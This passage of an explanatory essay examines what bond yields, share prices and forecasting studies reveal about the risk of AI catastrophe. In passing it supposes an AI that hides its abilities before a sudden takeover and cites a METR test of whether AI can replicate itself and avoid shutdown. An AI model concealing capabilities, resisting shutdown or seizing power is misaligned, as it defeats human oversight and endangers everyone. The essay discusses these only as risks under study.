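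Other critics think the plan asks for too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough once AI is improving itself, and six 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

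The race model partly supports Lifland's view that an international deal is needed. A national law could turn all of a country's companies into something like one careful team, but it would leave a race between two countries. If each country regards the other's victory as nearly as bad as extinction, e is close to 1, and with μ still at 1 the chance of disaster is about 50%. Amodei's background belief about authoritarian states therefore affects his estimate in two ways. It makes a pause look more dangerous and, if the other side feels the same way, makes the race more dangerous too.

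## What bond yields and share prices say about AI catastrophe

Governments and companies in such a race can misjudge the danger or play it down. Anyone who lends money for 30 years has a reason to judge it independently, because repayment is worthless to them if AI kills everyone first. In January 2023 three economics researchers, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They argued that real interest rates (the return on lending after subtracting inflation) would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether investors thought it would make people extremely rich or kill them. Rates were low, so either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who recognised their mistake could profit from it.

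In both halves of the argument, people have little reason to save, because they expect either to be rich soon or to die soon. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest.

### Deriving the interest rate

Take a saver who spends c dollars this year and expects to spend c(1 + g) next year, where g is the growth rate of her consumption. She is deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. Lending it costs her u′(c), the satisfaction she would have got from spending it now. Next year she gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(c(1 + g)) to her. She discounts this benefit a little because she is impatient, which multiplies it by e^(−ρ). She also multiplies it by 1 − h, where h is the chance that humanity goes extinct during the year. She is indifferent between lending and spending when

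u′(c) = e^(−ρ) (1 − h) (1 + r) u′(c(1 + g))

If r were higher than this, savers would lend more and push it down, and if it were lower, they would lend less and push it up.

Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−γ). The number γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if γ is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. The same number also describes how much people dislike gambles, so its usual name is risk aversion. With this assumption c cancels out, leaving (1 + g)^γ = e^(−ρ)(1 − h)(1 + r). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives

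r = ρ + h + γg

The real interest rate is therefore the sum of impatience (ρ), the annual extinction hazard (h), and the product of risk aversion and growth. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, though they normally include h in ρ.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate r is 3%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Growth of 30% would raise r to 31%. Real rates in the data for their original post had never gone above 5%, and the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which meant buyers accepted losing about 70% of their money's purchasing power by repayment. Those buyers can't have been very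 confident that AI would bring either great wealth or extinction.

### How much extinction risk would show up

The size of the effect depends heavily on when people expect the danger. If a forecaster puts the probability of extinction over T years at P and assumes the risk is constant over that period, the annual hazard is −ln(1 − P)/T.

| Chance of extinction | Spread evenly over | Percentage points added to real yields |
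|---|---|---|
| 20% | the years to 2100 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 30 years | 0.7 |
| 20% | 10 years | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 years | 6.9 |
| 95% | 10 years | 30 |

Only the effects in the last two rows would be unmistakable. If bond investors all switched from the view of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics to that of their worried forecasters, whose median forecast was 20% by 2100, yields would rise by about 0.3 points. For comparison, Phillips (2026) reports in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* that the five-year real yield rose 0.66 points in September of that year. Bond yields are therefore almost useless for settling the two groups' disagreement, unless the worried group places most of its 20% within the next decade or so.

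Growth has a smaller effect than the 31% figure suggests, because it is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI makes people ten times richer in ten years than they would otherwise be. With γ at 1, a dollar would then be worth a tenth of its usual value to them. The average value of a future dollar is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91 of normal, and yields would rise by 0.94 percentage points to make up for this. Averaging the growth rates instead would give 2.3 points. If the same 10% were a chance of extinction, the future dollar would be worth 0.90 of normal and yields would rise by 1.05 points. It is therefore hard to tell from bond prices whether investors expect enormous growth or extinction.

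Uncertainty about ordinary growth also lowers yields, because people save more in case things go badly. If growth is roughly normally distributed, the formula gains the term −½γ²V, where V is the variance of growth. With γ at 2, raising the standard deviation of annual growth from 2% to 10% lowers the interest rate by about 1.9 percentage points, which almost cancels the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

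In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called the method a "simple gut check" on claims that growth of 30%, or even 10%, will arrive soon. He said 5% growth would be astonishing by American standards but hard to detect from interest rates.

### Whether rates follow growth and death in practice

The formula is standard, but economists have disagreed for years about whether real rates rise with expected growth. The question is hard to settle largely because most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers have to guess what inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues avoided this problem by using inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. They also collected professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries over about 30 years, and subtracted expected inflation from ordinary yields to estimate real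 rates.

Higher expected growth went with higher real rates in both datasets. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, averaging about 0.53. At that average, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates instead of 28, which would still be obvious.

However, no country in the sample expected growth close to 30%, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Changes in growth forecasts also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. These results are correlations, and the 2023 draft planned a causal test based on patent announcements but did not yet include it. According to Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates move with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies, which used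 shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

There is no such record for extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at how people respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there expected longer lives, saved more and spent more on schooling. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings are good evidence that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. The prospect of extinction should have a stronger effect, since people's heirs would die too. But most people find a genetic test far more convincing than an argument about AI, and savers who don't believe the argument won't change their behaviour.

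### Betting on the end of the world

Chow and colleagues argue that a person who expects doom can profit before it happens, even though nobody can collect on a bet that pays out after everyone is dead. She can borrow while rates are low and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research, or she can bet against long-term bonds and profit when other investors become frightened and yields rise. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its price if its yield rises by one percentage point. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

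Neither borrowing more nor betting against bonds works very well. A person who sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to pay 2.2 points more interest than she otherwise would, but the rate on unsecured personal loans exceeds the government's by much more than that, so she will probably just save a bit less. The bet against bonds pays off only if other people become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Someone who expects a sudden takeover by an AI that has hidden its abilities doesn't expect there to be time, so yields carry the least information about the scenario that the most worried people describe.

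Professional investors also can't spend their clients' savings before an extinction they expect. They can only move the money from one asset to another, and extinction would make every asset worthless. A fund manager who privately expects extinction can therefore do little about it at work, except try to predict whether ordinary households will start saving less.

Fund managers also have little reason to study the question. Their clients judge them every quarter, and a manager who loses money for five years on a correct ten-year forecast will probably be fired before it comes true. The standard reply is that a few rich, well-informed traders can move the price enough to make a market efficient, even if most traders are poorly informed. This is more persuasive for a share whose value will become clear next year than for a 30-year bond. Many owners of long bonds are pension funds and insurers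 that hold them to match payments they have promised. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, suspects that this is why the US Treasury found too few sellers when it tried to buy back long-dated bonds that September.

Still, the bet against bonds would have done well. The 30-year real yield was about 2.95% on 24 September 2026, by Kotok's figure, against 1.6% at the end of 2022. An inflation-linked bond bought at the end of 2022, with a single payment due 30 years later, would have lost about a quarter of its real value by that September. An investor could therefore have profited from the bet without a catastrophe occurring, though this doesn't vindicate the argument about AI, because yields rose for several other reasons too.

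### Disasters that people survive

The extinction term doesn't cover disasters that people survive. Chow and colleagues point out that such a disaster may lower real rates if it destroys wealth, because people save more to prepare for it. This matters for interpreting yields because many definitions of AI catastrophe include outcomes that most people survive.

Fear of impoverishment can lower interest rates more than fear of extinction raises them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that within ten years AI reduces a typical saver's income to a fifth of what it would have been. With γ at 1, a dollar would then be worth five times as much to her. The average value of a future dollar rises to 1.4 times normal (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), so she would accept 3.4 percentage points less interest a year on a ten-year bond. A 10% chance of extinction would have raised the rate by only 1.05 points. A 2.5% chance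 of this loss of income would exactly offset the effect of a 10% chance of extinction. A low yield could therefore mean that investors see no danger from AI, or that they fear two dangers whose effects on the yield cancel out.

### Testing two things at once

Fama pointed out that every test of market efficiency also tests a model, because a researcher needs a model of what the right price would be to decide whether the actual price is right. Economists call this the joint-test or joint-hypothesis problem. The claims that transformative AI is coming soon, that investors know it, and that the Ramsey rule describes how they respond can't all be true if real yields are low, but we can't tell from the yields which claim is false.

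Several models weaken the third claim. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', they will want an extra dollar no less when everybody gets rich at once, so interest rates needn't rise. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that something similar can happen if the economy keeps producing new goods. A rich medieval king would have had little use for more money once he had enough food and castles, but he might have paid a fortune for antibiotics. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth can take different forms.

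Chow and colleagues note that in both models the prospect of growth stops affecting interest rates, but the prospect of extinction still raises them. The extinction half of the argument is therefore more secure in theory, but it involves smaller numbers, and there is less evidence about how investors behave in that case.

Inequality is another possible gap in the argument. If AI will enrich only a few thousand people in California, everyone else still has good reason to save. Chow and colleagues answer that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the future rich would dominate, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefits throughout the economy. The first answer works only if the future rich trade freely in the same bonds as everyone else, and researchers have questioned that assumption in later models.

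### Why share prices are harder to read

High prices for AI companies might seem a more direct sign of what investors expect. But a share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted at the interest rate, and faster growth raises both. If dividends grow at rate g for ever, and leaving aside any extra return that investors want for taking risks, the price is the next dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule gives

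price ÷ dividend = 1 / (ρ + h + (γ − 1)g)

Growth therefore lowers share prices if γ is above 1 and raises them if γ is below 1. (The 2023 paper reverses this condition, but its example is correct.) In the table, ρ is 3%.

| What investors expect | Price as a multiple of dividends, γ = 2 | Price as a multiple of dividends, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 20 | 50 |
| 4% growth, no extinction risk | 14 | 100 |
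| 2% growth, 2.2% extinction hazard every year | 14 | 24 |

Doubling the growth rate and adding a serious extinction risk have almost the same effect on prices when γ is 2, but opposite effects when γ is 0.5. In the second case, a combination of the two could leave prices unchanged. Economists disagree about the right value of γ. Chow and colleagues note that asset-pricing specialists tend to choose values below 1, while macroeconomists often choose values above 1.

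The value of individual AI companies raises more problems. A company that builds transformative AI may not keep the profits, either because it has promised some of them away, as OpenAI had in 2023, or because a government seizes them. The leading laboratories were also mostly private then, so an index of listed shares could have missed them, though this matters less now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Share prices are also not much help in estimating the risk of catastrophe, because a high price is compatible with a substantial chance of extinction. An investor who expects either enormous profits or death can sensibly pay a high price, since she would have no use for the money if she died.

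### What happened to yields when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi asked whether yields move when news about AI arrives, rather than whether they are too low. The July 2026 version of their paper covers the 31 major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025, which fell on 30 different dates. They tracked the yields of US government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-linked (TIPS), from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

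Yields fell, on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. It began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Something else may have moved yields at the same time as the releases. The windows also overlap heavily, because 30 windows of 61 trading days total more than twice the length of the whole period. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to divide each day's change among the nearby releases, assuming that their effects add up. To test the result, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same calendar year, 5,000 times, and counted how often chance produced as large a change. In a second test, they kept the dates and shifted the series of yields forwards or backwards, which allows for laboratories timing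 their releases in response to one another.

They also used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to sort the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI. For 17 of the release dates, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that date, and for 13 it moved later. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields.

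| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news dates | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news dates | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly weak for releases as a whole, but much stronger for those that suggested fast progress. The result for these good-news releases kept its direction whichever three dates Andrews and Farboodi dropped, though dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. This check was especially important for the date when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier. The effect on long-dated bonds also remained after comparisons with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and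 technology conferences.

Under the Ramsey rule, news of rapid AI progress should raise yields, because people expect faster growth or fear extinction, but yields fell, which is puzzling. Taken literally, the simplest version of the model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions total about 1.5 and 2.9 points.

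The second total is very hard to believe. The ten-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so fear or hope about extreme outcomes can't have contributed 2.9 points unless the other terms in the formula were negative. Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence that extreme outcomes aren't the whole explanation. If everybody dies, ordinary bonds and TIPS both become worthless, so a change in the probability of extinction should alter their prices in the same proportion. But ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years and longer, although the result was only marginally significant.

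Share prices gave little help. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much more around releases than around random dates.

### Rival explanations for falling yields

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has a model in which AI speeds up growth but lowers interest rates. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes growth rising from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. This can happen because people own different assets. AI makes shareholders richer, while people who mostly hold safe bonds expect their wages to lose value and therefore save more. Bond prices then reflect these savers' pessimism rather than the average outlook for the economy.

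A year earlier, Maresca had published a model with the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. The same economist thus derived both a large rise and a fall in rates from coherent models with reasonable assumptions, which clearly illustrates the joint-test problem.

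Ricardo Caballero of MIT proposes that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and because they save a larger share of what they have, more money goes into safe bonds. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest instead that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* finds both precautionary saving and improved public finances plausible. If safer government debt were the explanation, the price of insurance against a US default should have moved, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

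Another explanation is hedging, or buying an asset because it will do well when the rest of one's life goes badly. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) discusses this as a reason AI progress might raise share prices. The saver in the earlier example has a 10% chance of losing four fifths of her income to AI. An AI share that will be worth $500 if this happens and $50 if it doesn't has an average payoff of $95. But because a dollar is worth five times as much to her in the bad case, she would give up a safe bond paying about $210 to get the share. Her willingness to pay that much might look like great optimism about AI, when she is buying insurance against it. The same fear would make her want safe bonds, so share prices could rise while bond yields fall.

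According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) found that yields fell around the release of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves, and rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One possible explanation is that closed models concentrate the gains among shareholders, as in Maresca's later economic model, while open ones spread them more widely. But Björkegren built on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, so his result isn't independent confirmation of theirs. It is also slightly at odds with their finding that adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, left their results much the same.

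No explanation predicts that yields should stay unchanged after bad news. The most likely reason they did is that the bad news wasn't very bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 encouraging ones.

### Yields and share prices in late 2026

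Real yields had risen a long way since Chow and colleagues' first post. The American ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and Lange reported a slightly higher figure four days later (*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year real yield had been close to 3% in August and September. The yield on ordinary 30-year bonds, which includes expected inflation, peaked at 5.66% in early October and had fallen to 5.30% by 23 November (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026).

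These yields are high by recent standards but far below what they would be if upheaval were widely expected. They are also compatible with quite different beliefs about extinction, so even someone willing to adopt the bond market's probability would have trouble working out what it is. If impatience is 1%, expected growth is 2% and γ is 1, the formula gives 3% and leaves no room for an extinction hazard. If γ is 0.5, close to what the cross-country data suggest, about one percentage point remains unexplained. Attributing all of it to extinction risk would imply a 9% chance of extinction within ten years.

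Much of the rise has more ordinary causes. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not investors expect a catastrophe. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank likewise thought investors might be expecting an AI productivity boom, according to *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026).

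Fear of AI seems to have pushed yields the other way at least once. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points, despite two inflation reports that would normally have raised it. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, blamed an AI scare that made investors worry about growth. One day's trading proves little, but the fall fits a fear of becoming poorer, not a fear of extinction.

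The S&P 500 was within 1% of its record in late September, but share prices had turned down by early December. On 4 December the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology and AI companies, fell 2.6% to 26,887, and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,292. The fall could reflect doubts about AI profits, higher real yields or fear of what AI might do, and the prices alone can't show how much each contributed.

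### How far a believer and a doubter should move

Even if markets are efficient, ordinary bond yields don't prove that AI is safe, because efficient prices reflect only public evidence. If AI is going to kill everyone in 2034, the public evidence in 2026 might still justify only a 5% chance of it, and efficient yields would then be just half a percentage point higher than without that risk. Public evidence also leaves out whatever the laboratories know about their unreleased models.

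Suppose a believer and a doubter both give extinction a 20% chance by 2100. The believer thinks that if extinction were coming within ten years, there would be a 30% chance of yields as ordinary as today's. The doubter puts that chance at 80%, because she thinks few investors have considered the question and fewer could profit from it. Both would expect yields like today's with 90% probability if extinction were further away or never came. The likelihood ratio for near extinction is therefore 0.33 for the believer and 0.89 for the doubter. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how people who agree on the chance of extinction by 2100 can disagree about how strongly today's yields count against near extinction.

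| How the 20% divides | Believer's new total | Doubter's new total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% within ten years, 15% later | 17% | 20% |
| 15% within ten years, 5% later | 11% | 19% |

The believer should move a long way only if he expects the danger soon, and the doubter should hardly move in either case.

Andrews and Farboodi's results should narrow the gap between the doubter and the believer somewhat. The results give the doubter a reason to accept that bond investors pay attention to AI, which she may have denied. But yields moved in the opposite direction to the Ramsey rule's prediction, so the believer should be less confident that he knows how frightened investors would behave. His likelihood ratio ought to move closer to 1, perhaps to a half. If he places most of the danger in the next ten years, his new total would be about 13% instead of 11%.

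A large rise in yields would be much stronger evidence than the current lack of one. If ten-year real yields rose to 8% or 10% without a borrowing boom or a financial crisis big enough to explain it, even the doubter would have to conclude that many investors expected an upheaval. She still couldn't tell from the yields whether they expected to become rich or to die.

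## What studies of disagreeing forecasters found

The believer, the doubter and most of the forecasters in the earlier examples are invented. Such examples can show how a background belief changes an estimate, but not how much of the real disagreement comes from background beliefs. To find out, researchers have compared groups of forecasters, surveyed AI experts and analysed what podcast guests say. In one study, two groups with opposing views argued for eight weeks.

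### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The eight-week study grew out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The rules rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

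By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those answers and reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
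| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result came five years before the median expert expected it and ten years before the median superforecaster did.

The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models. Treating them as one surprise of average size favours the experts' picture of AI progress by a factor of about 2.8, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65. Using the factor of 2.8, someone who began by trusting both pictures equally should now give the experts' picture a probability of about 74%. If she also weighted the two groups' extinction forecasts that way, her own estimate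 would rise from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that people who forecast AI progress well also judge its dangers well. Across all resolved questions, the correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risk was close to zero. The Institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

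The experts may have forecast AI better partly because they tend to expect fast change in any field. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Their forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, while the superforecasters' was 32 times. Two fields are too few to prove a general tendency, but they are a reason not to credit the experts' AI results entirely to insight.

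The results damaged the superforecasters' credibility more than the AI experts', because the main reason to trust superforecasters is their record. Most of that record comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and they forecast AI less accurately than the experts did over about three years. But both groups underestimated AI progress, so anyone in either group whose low estimate of risk depended on slow progress has a reason to raise it.

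Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change. This seems to support the belief that the world changes slowly, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the questions were about improbable events that then didn't happen. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe will be right on such questions until one occurs.

A better test comes in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

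### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that many participants had never properly considered the case for AI risk. To test this and other explanations, Rosenberg and colleagues brought 22 people together in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were worried about AI. The organisers found these eleven through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat.

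The sceptics read essays that make the case for worry, and they questioned specialists, including some from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

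| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but only by about 8% in log-odds. Most of the movement came from six worried participants who lowered their estimates, and argument doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release. One of them went from 60% to 30%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.29. The news had changed their view of how well society corrects danger, one of the background beliefs in question.

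Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or had different worldviews that went beyond AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, changing the subtitle's emphasis from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its limits.

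### Whether the two sides had heard each other

Lack of engagement was a poor explanation for the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their lists matched well. Worried participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone would be hard, and the case for risk was mostly theoretical. Sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why competition might make developers careless.

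People can summarise an argument without feeling its force, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars asked about their own adversarial collaborations described a change of belief, while 24% described none and the rest said it was complicated.

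By contrast, Field suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, that unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas may explain more scepticism than real disagreement does. He asked the experts how well they knew several of these ideas, and those who were less familiar with them tended to be less worried. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and survival.

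His numbers are weak evidence for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so they alone could produce much of the correlation.

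Field also ran a small experiment, which avoids the problem of telling cause from effect. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions hardly changed. But only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per reading, and a passage that takes a few minutes to read is a weak treatment. The sceptics' 80 hours were a much stronger test of exposure, and their views also changed very little.

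A machine learning researcher who has never come across the arguments might still well change her mind on hearing them, but disagreement between people who already know the arguments must come from something other than exposure.

### What evidence could settle by 2030

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The METR question, which asked whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, was the best crux for bringing the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of opponents.

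They illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.20%, and a worried participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap widens. If METR doesn't find them, Yael falls to 19.4%. The second outcome is more likely, so on average the gap shrinks by about one percentage point.

Most sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave this finding only a 1% chance. The gap between Yael and the median sceptic would then grow from about 23 to about 30 percentage points, but shrink by a third in log-odds. Comparing only percentages therefore obscures how much the two sides agree about what such a finding would mean.

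The expected effect is also small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that he will soon put it at 1%, because then his estimate should already be higher. Two confident people who disagree will nearly always expect to go on disagreeing. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how much the next few years will change their minds, since the most persuasive events are the ones that somebody thought wouldn't happen.

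Answering some familiar questions would do little to bring the two groups closer together. Learning how AI had affected GDP in the short term would close about 0.1% of the gap, and learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems would widen it by about 1.6%. Seven of eight worried participants said that success in mathematics would make them more worried, while six of nine sceptics said it would make no difference. AI has since begun to solve such problems, so if the participants reacted as they predicted, they now disagree slightly more than they did in 2023.

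Forecasters may not change their estimates as they predicted. Several worried participants expected particular policies to have little effect on their estimates, but lowered them during the project because of news about policy. Another question concerned two deadly AI incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group treated this as one of the most alarming things that could happen. After about an hour, the median worried participant said it would lower his estimate to 17%, presumably because such incidents might provoke a response. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

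### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. This would count as having happened only if more than 60% of a panel of leading American economists agreed that it had.

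The worried group and the sceptics disagreed greatly about AI's consequences. Both forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that this question is ambiguous. It could cover a world where people follow the advice of AIs that serve them well, or one where people gradually become AIs. Some participants also didn't consider displacement a bad outcome. Different readings of the question therefore explain part of the 405-year difference between the medians, though they could hardly explain all of it.

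The groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people so miserable that average life satisfaction fell below four out of ten.

| When the first such outcome happens | Worried, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
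| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The worried group gave a 40% chance of such an outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger reads this as a sign that both groups fear AI but disagree about timing.

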